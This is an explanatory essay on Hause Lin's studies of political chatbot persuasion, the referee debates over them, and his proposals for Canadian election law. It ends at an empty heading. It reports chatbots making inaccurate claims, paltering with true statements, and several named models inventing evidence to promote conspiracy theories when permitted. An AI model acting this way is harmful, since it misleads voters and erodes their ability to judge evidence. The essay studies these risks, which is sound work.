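# Hause Lin on AI Persuasion, Elections and Democracy

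## The claim that a short conversation with a chatbot can shift voters

Hause Lin is a computational social scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and an AI Policy Fellow at Mila, an artificial intelligence institute in Quebec. Lin runs large experiments on how AI systems affect the information people receive and their decisions, and has worked with Google, Meta, the World Bank Group and the UK AI Safety Institute, according to Mila (2025). In December 2025, *Nature* published a study, with Lin as first author, which found that people who chatted for a few minutes with a chatbot promoting a political candidate moved, on average, towards that candidate. The chatbots ran on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce written replies. Lin also co-authored a companion study in *Science* on what makes these chatbots more persuasive.

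Two senior co-authors have explained the research to the press. David Rand of Cornell University spoke to AFP, in an interview carried by Free Malaysia Today as *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, to 404 Media for *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, and to Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. MIT News notes that he also appeared in New Scientist. Gordon Pennycook, also of Cornell, discussed the Canadian findings in CBC's *New study finds AI chatbots can influence some Canadians to change their vote* (2025). In *Governing AI Persuasion* (2026), a policy brief for Mila, Lin calls chatbots "meaningfully more persuasive than traditional political advertising" and proposes bringing them under Canadian election law.

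### How the experiments worked

The *Nature* study is a set of survey experiments in which the researchers recruited people, randomly assigned them to a conversation, and questioned them before and after it. Rand and colleagues described the procedure to the journal's referees in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the peer review file *Nature* released for the paper.

In the U.S. experiment, participants first rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). They also reported how likely they were to vote and whom they would choose if the election were held that day. Each person was then randomly assigned to name and discuss either the policy issue or the personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them.

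A second random draw assigned each person to a chatbot promoting either Harris or Trump. The chatbot received the person's preference score and voting plans. Its instructions were to be respectful and fact-based, address the person's concerns, and increase support for its candidate. Its other goal was to encourage its candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting.

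Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot. Participants' opening messages averaged about 32 words in the United States, 24 in Canada and 15 in Poland. According to published accounts, the conversation lasted between six and ten minutes. Participants then answered the preference and voting questions again, and the researchers compared the two sets of answers.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two chatbots, so the two groups should have been alike at the start, and a difference between them afterwards points to the conversation. Dropouts could have biased the comparison if, for example, many Trump supporters assigned to the pro-Harris chatbot had quit. Of the 2,457 people who completed the opening questions, 2,306 finished the study, and the researchers found no evidence that dropout rates differed between the chatbots.

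Accounts differ on what participants expected. According to the peer review file, the researchers told them that they would be talking to an AI, that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral. A press release carried by Nature Asia (2025) instead describes participants as knowing that the AI would try to persuade them. The difference matters because people who expect an attempt to persuade them may resist it.

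The researchers surveyed the U.S. participants again between October 4 and November 2, 2024. Of these, 1,936 (84 percent) responded, on average 41 days after their conversation.

The same team ran a smaller study on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs and then repeated the candidate experiment in two other countries. The Canadian study took place in the final week of the federal campaign, CBC reports, and all of its conversations were in English.

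| Experiment | Participants | Timing | What the chatbots promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. presidential election | 2,306 | August 22 to September 5, 2024 | Kamala Harris or Donald Trump |
| Massachusetts ballot measure | 501 | Week before the November 2024 election | A vote for or against legalization |
| Canadian federal election | 1,530 | April 2025 | Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre |
| Polish presidential election | 2,118 | Before the 2025 election | Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki |

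In the Canadian and Polish versions, unlike the U.S. one, every participant discussed a policy issue, and the researchers used several language models, which were about equally persuasive. They also gave some participants a restricted chatbot, such as one that had to argue without facts. The main results for Canada and Poland therefore come from only part of each sample.

### Points, switched votes and persistence

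Opposed voters, those who did not support the chatbot's candidate before the conversation, moved the most on the preference scale. The Cornell press release *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris in conversations about policy. In Canada and Poland, opposed voters moved by about 10 points, which Rand called "a shockingly large effect."

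People who already favored the chatbot's candidate moved less, partly because many were already at or near the end of the scale. This lowers the average for the whole sample. In a *Nature* commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the U.S. effect at around 2 to 3 points. One referee summarized the effects on the Massachusetts ballot measure, where opinions were presumably less settled, as roughly 10 to 23 points depending on the group.

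Vote switching, a separate measure, is a change in the candidate a participant says they would vote for. In the United States, 1 in 21 switched to Harris and 1 in 35 to Trump, according to CBC. Rand told AFP that the rate was about 1 in 25 in the United States and roughly 1 in 10 in Canada and Poland.

The average shift in points on the scale does not measure how many people switched their vote. A voter who moves from 95 to 85 very likely still backs Trump, while one who moves from 51 to 49 might change their vote. An average shift of 3.9 points could come from many small shifts or a few large ones. Referee 3, one of the journal's anonymous reviewers, raised this problem with the example of someone who moves from 100 to 98.

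On the voting question, the share of US participants choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after conversations with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after conversations with the pro-Trump one. These are net changes across everyone in the group, so people who moved in the opposite direction count against the total. In Canada and Poland, the rise was about 10 percentage points among people who had not initially supported the chatbot's candidate. The scale and the voting question give similar numbers in those two countries, which may be why press accounts use "points" and "percentage points" interchangeably, even though they are different quantities.

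Persistence is the share of the immediate effect still present weeks later, not the share of switchers who stayed switched. Lin puts it at about 30 percent after more than a month, and Referee 1 cites about 34 percent after 41 days. If the fraction applied evenly, a shift of 3.9 points would have shrunk to about 1.3 points by the follow-up. Rand told AFP that effects lasting a month are comparatively rare in social science, which is a fair defense of the result. But most of the movement had faded before election day, and there is no comparable figure for the larger Canadian and Polish effects.

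### Where the published figures disagree

Lin writes that in Canada, 1 in 11 voters who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot switched to Carney, while Pennycook told CBC it was 1 in 9. Both give 1 in 13 for Poilievre. The difference between the Carney figures, about 9 and 11 percent, is small, but they describe the same experiment and neither co-author explains it.

The U.S. switching figures have a different problem, an unclear denominator. CBC describes the 1 in 21 and 1 in 35 as shares of the respondents who took part. *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, a news digest by Briefly, applies the 1 in 35 only to people who had first said they would not vote for Trump. The narrower reading fits the study's other numbers better. If 1 in 21, or 4.8 percent, were a share of everyone who met the pro-Harris chatbot, the net gain of 2.1 points would mean that more than half as many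 people abandoned Harris as moved to her after hearing the case for her. That would be odd, but the available accounts do not rule it out.

Reports of the pro-Trump effect also conflict. Waldron and 404 Media both state that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump, while the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Science News reports that Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump, and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. Lin and his co-authors told the referees that the pro-Trump chatbot was, if anything, the less effective of the two, which supports Waldron and 404 Media on the direction, as does AFP's account. The size of the smaller effect remains unresolved. The 1.51 and 2.3 figures may describe different subsets of the conversations, such as those about policy and those about character, but no source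 confirms this.

### The comparison with advertising

These shifts are usually compared with the effects of political advertising. Lin compares the Canadian shift of about 10 percentage points with a typical 0.5 to 2 points for television and digital advertising. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice lower, at under one percentage point. Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift towards Harris as roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 U.S. elections.

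The last comparison uses the strongest U.S. result. If that result is four times the effect of an advertisement, an advertisement is worth about one point, and the pro-Trump chatbot's effect of 1.51 points is about one and a half times as large. Lin's comparison has a similar weakness, because the figure of 10 points describes opposed voters in Canada, who had the most room to move. In the United States, the net changes in vote choice across all participants were 2.1 and 1.4 percentage points, around the top of Lin's range for advertising.

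The effects also differed by country. Rand suggested to 404 Media that Americans had already heard so much about Harris and Trump that new arguments had less effect, whereas Canadian campaigns are short. The authors gave the referees two more possible reasons: the U.S. contest had two main parties while Canada's had several, and the U.S. chatbot had the confusing task of winning over the other side's voters while discouraging them from voting. Whatever the reason, an effect measured in a Canadian election is not directly comparable with the effects of advertisements tested in American ones.

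Pennycook pointed out to CBC that participants spent six to eight minutes with the chatbot, rather than watching a quick ad. Six minutes is as long as twelve 30-second commercials. The published comparison between one conversation and one advertisement reasonably describes what happened to each participant, but it is little help in judging which method persuades more per minute of a voter's attention.

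### The referee's objections

Starting in the first round of review, Referee 1 questioned the effect size. The referee wrote that a shift of 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale might not amount to much in a national election full of competing messages, and that claims of a meaningful influence on outcomes could be an overreach. The referee also objected that the paper tested many outcomes. With enough tests, some results will look significant by chance, so researchers often apply a stricter standard, called a correction for multiple comparisons.

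Lin and his co-authors first replied that they were "confused" by the request. They argued that they had registered their main outcomes in advance and that the Canadian and Polish experiments had since reproduced the main result. They added that such corrections change how much evidence is needed to call a result significant, but not the estimated size of the effect. On the size of the shift, they pointed to the changes in vote choice, especially the 10-point changes in Canada and Poland.

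Referee 1 was not persuaded and, in a second report, counted more than 40 outcome models in the supplement. The referee maintained that, after correction, the effects "converge with earlier human-generated interventions," and suggested softening the phrase "meaningfully more persuasive than traditional ads." This time the revision included the corrections and labeled the exploratory analyses as such. One secondary contrast in the psychedelics study no longer passed the threshold, so the revision dropped a sentence that relied on it. The main conclusions did not change, and Referee 1 had no further concerns in the third round.

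The authors were right on the statistical point. A correction for multiple comparisons would not shrink a 3-point shift to 1 point, and there was no real risk that the main effects were flukes. The referee's doubt about the size of the effects is harder to dismiss, and the authors partly accepted it. During review, they added to the paper's discussion that the effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the U.S. presidential election. Lin's brief, however, uses nearly the same wording that Referee 1 had asked the authors to soften. The brief's claim is defensible for Canada and Poland, but the more cautious statement in the peer review file is more reliable for the United States.

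### From stated intentions to election results

The co-authors also differ in emphasis on what the shifts could do. Pennycook told CBC that if someone aimed the technology at the right voters in particular districts, "then you could flip an election." The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose a candidate leads a Canadian electoral district by 1,000 votes. Each voter who switches from the leader to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so about 500 switches would erase it. If 1 in 13 of the leader's supporters switched after a chatbot conversation, a campaign would need about 6,500 of them to complete one, and every switcher would have to actually vote for the runner-up.

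Rand was more careful about that last step, and told AFP that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes." Science News went further and reported that the U.S. chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. That is a reasonable description of 1 in 21, though that number would matter a great deal in a close race. The experiments cannot show how many of the people who switched would have voted that way. For ethical reasons, the researchers debriefed participants before the election, explicitly to avoid affecting their votes.

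## The warning that persuasive chatbots mislead

Lin writes in the Mila brief that the most persuasive chatbots "are also more likely to be misleading." The main support for this is the companion study in *Science*, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In the study, nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and the conversations covered 707 issues. Lin, one of its ten authors, helped host the models and edit the paper.

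### The role of facts

For each conversation, the researchers randomly picked one of eight sets of instructions for the chatbot. In one, they told it to focus on facts and evidence. In others, they told it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or draw out the person's views before arguing. In a basic version, they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

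Chatbots instructed to use facts shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those given the basic instruction. Appealing to moral values and encouraging people to talk were both less effective than the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, by about 0.3 points per extra claim, and the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across the experimental conditions. However, the researchers varied the instructions, not the number of claims. A chatbot told to use evidence may also change its tone or organize its argument better, and some of the added persuasion may come from those changes.

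Rand thinks chatbots make false claims because they have only so many accurate ones to make for any position. When a chatbot runs out, he told Scientific American for *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, it starts "grasping at straws and making up claims." This is an interpretation of the results. Checking whether a chatbot's claims become less accurate as a conversation goes on would test it more directly.

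The *Nature* team instead tested chatbots in Canada and Poland that had to argue without facts. These were significantly less persuasive than the standard ones. In Poland, the researchers also told another group of chatbots not to personalize their arguments, and gave a third group no advice on how to persuade. Neither change made a significant difference.

Referee 3 was unsure what the no-facts instruction had removed. According to *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, it told the chatbot to focus on the candidate's qualifications without citing specific facts about them, and also prohibited "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking." The referee called this "extremely lobotomizing," asked what an unspecific fact would be, and requested examples.

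The authors supplied examples. One restricted chatbot compared Mark Carney to a seasoned captain steering through turbulent waters, and then to a skilled gardener, without mentioning anything Carney had done. The authors also showed that the instruction had almost eliminated facts and evidence and that the chatbots used storytelling and rapport-building instead, and Referee 3 was satisfied.

Some doubt remains, because the restricted chatbots also made far fewer attempts to answer objections in advance or to get people thinking. The test therefore shows that a chatbot persuades less when it is deprived of facts and reasoning together. The Polish results do support the authors' case. Banning personalization there did not reduce persuasion by a comparable amount, so an extra restriction does not automatically make a chatbot less persuasive.

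### Accuracy on the left and the right

In the *Nature* study, the researchers did not try to get around the chatbots' safeguards. To check whether the chatbots had kept to the facts as instructed, they had both Perplexity AI, a language model that searches the web, and a politically balanced group of people rate the accuracy of the chatbots' statements. Most statements were accurate, but in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. The researchers also compared opening replies from 12 models in the Harris–Trump version. Accuracy varied a good deal between models, but the pro-Trump replies were consistently less accurate.

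Some of the "inaccurate" claims were matters of emphasis. One chatbot argued that Trump's tax reforms and focus on jobs had led to substantial economic growth, and that this showed his competence. Perplexity rated this inaccurate because much of the growth continued a trend from the Obama years. Another chatbot praised Harris's unwavering commitment on health care, racial justice and immigration. Perplexity rated that inaccurate because she had changed her position on several of these issues. Referee 2 had asked whether claims like these can be fact-checked or are simply arguments.

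If judgments about selective evidence favor one side, some of the gap could come from the rating method. The human raters are a safeguard against that. The gap also appeared in Canada and Poland, where every conversation was about policy, so arguments about character cannot fully explain it.

Rand attributes the difference to training data. He told 404 Media that models essentially learn from the internet, so if online content includes many more inaccurate claims from the right than from the left, the models will pick up the same bias. 404 Media notes that right-leaning politicians and members of the public tend to share more inaccurate information online. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not vary the training data. Three right-leaning candidates, including Trump, are also a small basis for a general rule about the political right.

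### Persuasion against accuracy

The *Science* study compared methods of persuasion instead of candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues used one model to extract 466,769 checkable claims and another, with web search, to rate their accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, the second model's ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

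The share of accurate claims fell when the researchers told the chatbots to use facts. With the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. Several other changes to the chatbots also affected accuracy.

| Change to the chatbot | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 percentage points |
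| Extra training on earlier successful conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 points, not significant | +4.9 percentage points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 percentage points |
| Instruction to use made-up information, compared with the ordinary facts instruction (largest Llama model) | −0.7 points, not significant | −2.5 percentage points |

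Lin writes that techniques for making chatbots more persuasive come "at the direct expense of factual accuracy." The methods that worked did reduce accuracy, but by widely varying amounts. Picking the most persuasive draft lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, much less than the drop between the two versions of GPT-4o.

The researchers saw some evidence that inaccuracy is a byproduct of persuasion and not its cause. Telling the chatbot to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and inaccurate claims did not appear to add any persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, stressed in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* that neither study claims inaccurate information is more persuasive. Rand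 likewise told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth."

The *Nature* results are consistent with this. The pro-Trump chatbot was less accurate than the pro-Harris one and no more effective, and conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than those about character. But this evidence is not conclusive. The researchers did not randomly vary accuracy in the *Nature* study, and the instruction to fabricate in the *Science* study raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which makes it a weak test of how lying affects persuasion.

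But Lin's warning does not depend on falsehoods being especially persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues singled out the 500 conversations that they predicted would be most persuasive. These averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate, while the average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent were inaccurate. The 500 conversations therefore averaged between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, and about 15 accurate claims instead of about five.

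### When the conclusion itself is false

Lin's brief also cites *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a study co-written by Rand and Pennycook but not Lin. The researchers asked nearly 4,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were rated false in fact-checking.

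The first chatbot was a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference was not significant. The standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards, was about equally effective and followed the instruction to promote the theory 97 percent of the time.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Chatbots promoting a theory now raised belief by just 4.6 points, partly because some argued against it instead. Chatbots arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11 points, about as much as before. This qualifies the trade-off in Lin's brief, since requiring accuracy removed much of a chatbot's persuasive power only when the facts contradicted its position.

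Accurate claims can also mislead. In the most accurate quarter of its conversations, the standard model still raised belief in the theories it promoted by 11.5 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Someone checking claims one at a time could easily miss it. Chatbots can also give incomplete information in ordinary use. Before the 2026 U.S. midterms, CyberScoop reported that they avoided some of the obvious errors of earlier models but still gave voters a less complete picture than state and local sources did.

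In the last experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. Among the three that mostly complied, the effect shrank as the share of false claims rose, from 41 percent for Claude to 89 percent for Gemini. The models differ in many other ways that could affect this comparison, but the result does not support the idea that more false claims mean more persuasion.

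Lin cites this work for the statement that training methods which make AI more persuasive "can even lead people to believe misinformation." That statement conflates two findings. Costello and colleagues instructed their chatbots to argue for a theory that was usually false, and let them lie in most of the experiments, but did not train them to be persuasive. The study supports a narrower warning that many chatbots will promote a falsehood on request and that undecided people will move towards believing it. The figures do not transfer directly to elections, because preferring a candidate is not a false belief in this sense.

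### From "grave threat" to "covert manipulation"

Early drafts of the *Nature* paper opened and closed with AI's potential to "pose a grave threat to democracy." Referee 2 thought this warning did not fit chatbots that were polite, civil and fairly accurate. The referee suggested that readers might find the results mildly reassuring if they compared the chatbots with cable news, social media and the theories of friends and family. Nai and Vargiu, who signed their review, asked whether the authors were mainly worried that chatbots could persuade like a campaign or that they could misinform. They thought the worst harm was more likely to come from misleading content flooding the public space than from one-on-one conversations.

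The authors replied that persuasion was their main concern. They moved the discussion of misinformation to the section on accuracy and toned down the rest. The "threat" in the abstract became an "important role" in future elections, and "dire consequences" became "profound consequences." The journal's press release, carried by Nature Asia, also uses "important role." The authors still kept the conversation transcripts private because others could use them to train models for unethical persuasion.

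Lin returned to the stronger language in the Mila brief, on which Rand and Pennycook gave feedback. He describes a "critical threat" in which AI models enable "covert manipulation" that could flip close elections and erode a shared basis of fact. Science News reported that Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University, similarly wrote in a *Science* commentary that persuasive fabrications with a political bias pose "a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance."

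The word "manipulation" does not fit well with the *Nature* paper. During review, Lin and his co-authors added that the models succeeded by politely providing relevant facts and evidence, "rather than being skilled manipulators." The word would better describe a campaign that deliberately used false or selective claims, as in the conspiracy experiments.

Whether "covert" applies is harder to decide. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but any who thought it was neutral did not know what it was trying to do. In that respect, it resembled a campaign chatbot with no named sponsor, not one posing as a human. Lin's proposed disclosure rules would address unnamed sponsors.

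It is uncertain whether hiding the AI would make it more persuasive. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that trust in everyday search and messaging tools might amplify the effects. But the *Nature* authors pointed their referees to recent working papers in which people changed their beliefs about as much whether the researchers presented the persuader as a human or as an AI. Covert use may already be happening. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public. The danger Lin's phrase describes is realistic, but his own experiments did not measure it.

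### The hopeful reading

The same results can also look encouraging. In the *Nature* experiments, opposed voters moved the most, and chatbots that used facts moved them further than chatbots that did not. These findings conflict with theories of politically motivated reasoning, which hold that partisans dismiss facts that challenge their side. Ethan Porter, who studies politics and misinformation at George Washington University, told Scientific American that facts and evidence "can form the bedrock of successful persuasion."

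Vargiu and Nai also drew a hopeful lesson from the studies, that civility and facts still matter, but noted that the researchers had told the chatbots to be civil. In Poland, though, even the chatbots that received no advice on how to persuade were very polite and relied heavily on facts.

Adina Roskies, a philosopher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, also welcomed the finding, but warned in the same article that people respond to "apparent facts, regardless of their accuracy." Her warning weakens the hopeful reading. Voters in a democracy are supposed to change their minds when given good evidence, but while talking to a chatbot they may not be able to tell good evidence from invented evidence.

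Costello and colleagues offer some firmer grounds for optimism. In their first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard the case against a conspiracy theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. After a second AI conversation rebutted the first chatbot's false claims, belief in the theory fell to about six points below where it had started. But the study provided that correction immediately, and a voter misled by a campaign's chatbot would have no correction arranged for them.

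## Lin's proposal to bring political chatbots under Canadian election law

In the Mila brief, Lin proposes five changes that would let voters know who is behind a political chatbot and make its cost easier to track as campaign spending. The changes would not ban political chatbots or police what they claim. Most of them build on the Canada Elections Act, which already limits federal campaign spending and requires campaigns to put their names on advertisements.

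### The placement-cost gap

The Act's main transparency rules apply to advertising. During an election and in a set period before one, campaign ads must carry a tagline naming whoever authorized them. Large online platforms must also keep a public registry of the political ads they run.

Elections Canada, the agency that runs federal elections, treats an online message as advertising only if it has, or would normally have, a placement cost, meaning a charge for advertising space or access to an audience. A party pays no such charge when it puts a chatbot on its own website or distributes it by email or text. Lin points out that the chatbot could then persuade voters without a tagline or a registry entry, and often without any notice that it is an AI.

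The gap in Canadian election law is in disclosure more than in spending. In its handbook, Elections Canada already tells campaigns to report the cost of designing, developing and distributing any online communication they use during an election, whether or not it counts as advertising. The cost of a party's chatbot would therefore count toward the party's spending limit, even if the chatbot ran on the party's own site. Lin acknowledges this and calls the existing framework "stronger than it first appears."

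### The five recommendations

Lin first asks Elections Canada to issue a note interpreting chatbots that promote or oppose a party or candidate as advertising or partisan activity. The agency already treats paid influencer posts as advertising, because the campaign is buying access to the influencer's audience. Lin also compares chatbots to canvassers, whose work the law regulates as partisan activity. Treating a chatbot as a canvasser would bring its cost under the spending rules but would not require a tagline naming its sponsor, because taglines apply to advertising.

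The next recommendation is to count paid distribution of a chatbot as a placement cost. A campaign might pay a website to host a chat widget, a platform to promote the chatbot, or an intermediary for each conversation. This is the most straightforward of the five recommendations because it applies an existing definition to a new format.

Lin then stretches the definition by suggesting that the computing fee for each conversation also resembles a placement cost. That fee pays for generating a reply rather than for reaching an audience, and an ordinary website may also cost more to host when more people visit. If Elections Canada accepted the argument, a chatbot on a party's own site would count as advertising, but Lin writes later in the brief that it generally would not.

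Lin recommends that campaigns list their chatbot expenses separately, including development, service fees and human oversight. Lin also wants Elections Canada to make clear that a chatbot's cost counts toward the spending limit even if it was built before the election. For a chatbot on a campaign's own site, the amount counted would include its development cost, or the commercial value of a similar system, plus running costs for the election period.

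These three changes need only new guidance, but spending rules may not restrain chatbots much. Peter Loewen, an elections scholar at Cornell, raised this problem on May 26, 2026, at hearings on election reform held by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs. According to the transcript, *Evidence* (2026), he said AI agents can spread political messages at a cost "close to zero," and that regulating them through spending limits would soon be "fighting last year's war."

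Another witness, Holly Ann Garnett of the Royal Military College of Canada, said a third party (an outside group or individual) can currently spend up to a little over $5,000 in one electoral district. If each chatbot conversation cost 10 cents, $5,000 would pay for 50,000 of them, not counting development. Itemized reports would still show that a campaign had used a chatbot, but the spending limit would hardly constrain the chatbot's use.

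The fourth recommendation builds on a 2024 proposal by the Chief Electoral Officer, who heads Elections Canada. He recommended that all electoral communications generated or altered by AI, whether paid or unpaid, carry a clear marker during regulated periods and party contests. Lin wants any such law to cover chatbots explicitly and to require a notice throughout the conversation that identifies the chatbot as an AI and discloses its sponsor.

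A public ad registry cannot easily capture conversations that differ for every user. Lin therefore proposes that sponsors keep a record of where the chatbot operates, which AI service it uses and what its instructions are, including what it may promote or oppose and which claims and topics are off limits. Elections Canada, or the Commissioner of Canada Elections, who enforces the Act, could ask to see the record.

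Eve Gaumond, a lawyer and doctoral student at the Université de Montréal, made a similar proposal to the committee. Parties that use robocalls must already give the telecommunications regulator their script and the numbers they called. Gaumond argued that parties using chatbots should at least disclose the chatbots' instructions and a list of the voters contacted. The list would be more intrusive than anything Lin proposes, because a party would have to identify people who can now use its website anonymously.

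Finally, Lin proposes that partisan chatbots disclose year-round who sponsors them and that they use AI, because the advertising rules lapse between elections. Lin's justification is that the effects persist. However, most of the U.S. effect had faded by the follow-up, and this provides little evidence about whether a conversation held two years before a vote would influence it.

A better reason for a year-round notice is that campaigns do not always know when the next election will be. Duff Conacher, co-founder of the advocacy group Democracy Watch, told the committee that pre-election spending limits do not apply when the government calls a snap election. A year-round notice would apply whenever the election was called.

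Parliament would have to pass both disclosure rules. Lin also suggests a law under which any chatbot deployed by a party, candidate or regulated third party would be presumed partisan during regulated periods. It would exempt news organizations, individual voters using chatbots non-commercially, and genuine academic research, including experiments like Lin's own.

Lin expects the spending rules to survive a challenge under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms because courts have upheld spending limits as a way to keep elections fair. The disclosure rules may be even easier to defend. Gerard Chipeur, a constitutional lawyer who personally opposes spending limits, told the committee that requiring groups to disclose their donors does not silence anyone. The same reasoning would apply to requiring disclosure of a chatbot's sponsor.

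### The same chatbot in three settings

Suppose a party builds a chatbot that argues for its leader. Its duties depend on where and when the party uses it.

| Setting | Duties now | What the brief would add |
|---|---|---|
| The party's own website, during an election | Report the cost as an election expense; no tagline or registry entry | Itemized costs, AI and sponsor notices, a record of instructions |
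| A paid widget on a news site, during an election | Report the cost; if the hosting fee is a placement cost, also a tagline and, on a large enough platform, a registry entry | Confirmation that the fee is a placement cost, itemized costs, an AI notice, a record of instructions |
| The party's own website, between elections | No tagline, registry entry or AI notice; development costs may count later if the party uses the chatbot in a campaign | AI and sponsor notices |

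Elections Canada could resolve the case of the party's chatbot widget on a news site without Parliament. The exemption for news organizations should not matter, because the party, not the news site, is deploying the chatbot. For a chatbot on the party's own site, new guidance would improve the cost reports, but voters would see nothing new until Parliament acted.

Guidance without legislation could therefore backfire. A party that disliked the tagline could move its chatbot from the news site to its own. News sites might also refuse to host political chatbots. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, notes that major platforms stopped carrying political ads in the European Union after the EU required them to disclose how those ads were targeted.

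### What Bill C-25 changed

Parliament has since amended the Canada Elections Act, but not in the way Lin proposes. Bill C-25, the Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026), became law on June 18, 2026. It does not mention AI or chatbots and adds no AI label, tagline or registry requirement.

The new law's main provision on AI concerns deepfakes, realistic AI-generated imitations of real people. Riehl (2026) explains in *Canada bans "sophisticated deepfakes" of political figures* that the old law prohibited people from posing as a candidate but not from faking a recording of one. The new law covers images and voice imitations that people are likely to mistake for a candidate, party leader or election official, if the person responsible intends to mislead. It exempts parody and satire.

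Some chatbots could fall under these rules. Someone who gave a chatbot Mark Carney's cloned voice to mislead voters could be committing an offense. So could someone who passed off a chatbot as a party's official one, because Canada also prohibits unauthorized material that falsely claims to come from a party. But a party's own chatbot that openly argues for the party in text breaks neither rule, however persuasive it is.

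Chief Electoral Officer Stéphane Perrault supported the bill but also asked for AI markers, according to the committee's *Evidence* (2026) for May 7. Parliament passed the bill without them. Chris Tenove, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, had advised that labeling all synthetic content was "not essential at this time." In a statement published as the Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions' *House of Commons Testimony*, he argued that such a rule would be hard to enforce and that the real problem was misleading content. The enforcement objection is weaker against Lin's proposal, because checking whether a party's chatbot displays a notice is much easier than tracing an altered image of unknown origin.

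Lin does not discuss Bill C-25 in the brief. Neither Lin nor anyone representing Mila testified at the May 26 hearing, and no written submission from either has been found. Elections Canada can still adopt the proposals that need only guidance, but the others need another bill.

One possibility is Bill C-34. The blogger arcanistzed writes in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem* that the bill includes a framework for regulated chatbot services, but that its chatbot provisions are less developed than those on social media. Tenove, McKay and Tworek argue in *Canadian Policy Responses to Artificial Intelligence–Generated Threats to Democratic Elections* that some disclosure rules are feasible in the near term, but that comprehensive AI regulation is unlikely without a significant political change. That favors a narrow proposal like Lin's, although Parliament has just passed up one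 chance to require AI labels.

### Anonymous and foreign operators

Lin warns that anyone in the world can run a persuasive chatbot cheaply. Yet the proposed presumption of partisanship applies to parties, candidates and regulated third parties, which the authorities can already find. The year-round notice would apply to any partisan chatbot, but an anonymous operator trying to deceive voters would leave it out.

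Bill C-25 does more to address foreign operators. The Act prohibits foreign individuals and organizations from knowingly spending money to directly promote or oppose a party or candidate. Perrault told the committee that the bill extends this ban beyond the election period. A foreign group that paid to run a pro-Poilievre chatbot would break the law even if the chatbot carried a sponsor notice. The bill also allows the Commissioner to share information with foreign investigators, which could help identify the group.

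Tenove noted that federal election officials, unlike British Columbia's election agency, cannot order the prompt removal of illegal impersonations or false claims about voting. Lin does not propose giving them that power over chatbots.

A disclosure rule could still help with enforcement. If every partisan chatbot had to name its sponsor, a missing notice could itself be a violation, and investigators would not need to prove the operator's intent. Conacher told the committee that election officials had described proving intent as essentially impossible. Lin does not make this enforcement argument, but it is one of the better ones for the proposal. Investigators would still have to find the operator before imposing a penalty.

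### False claims

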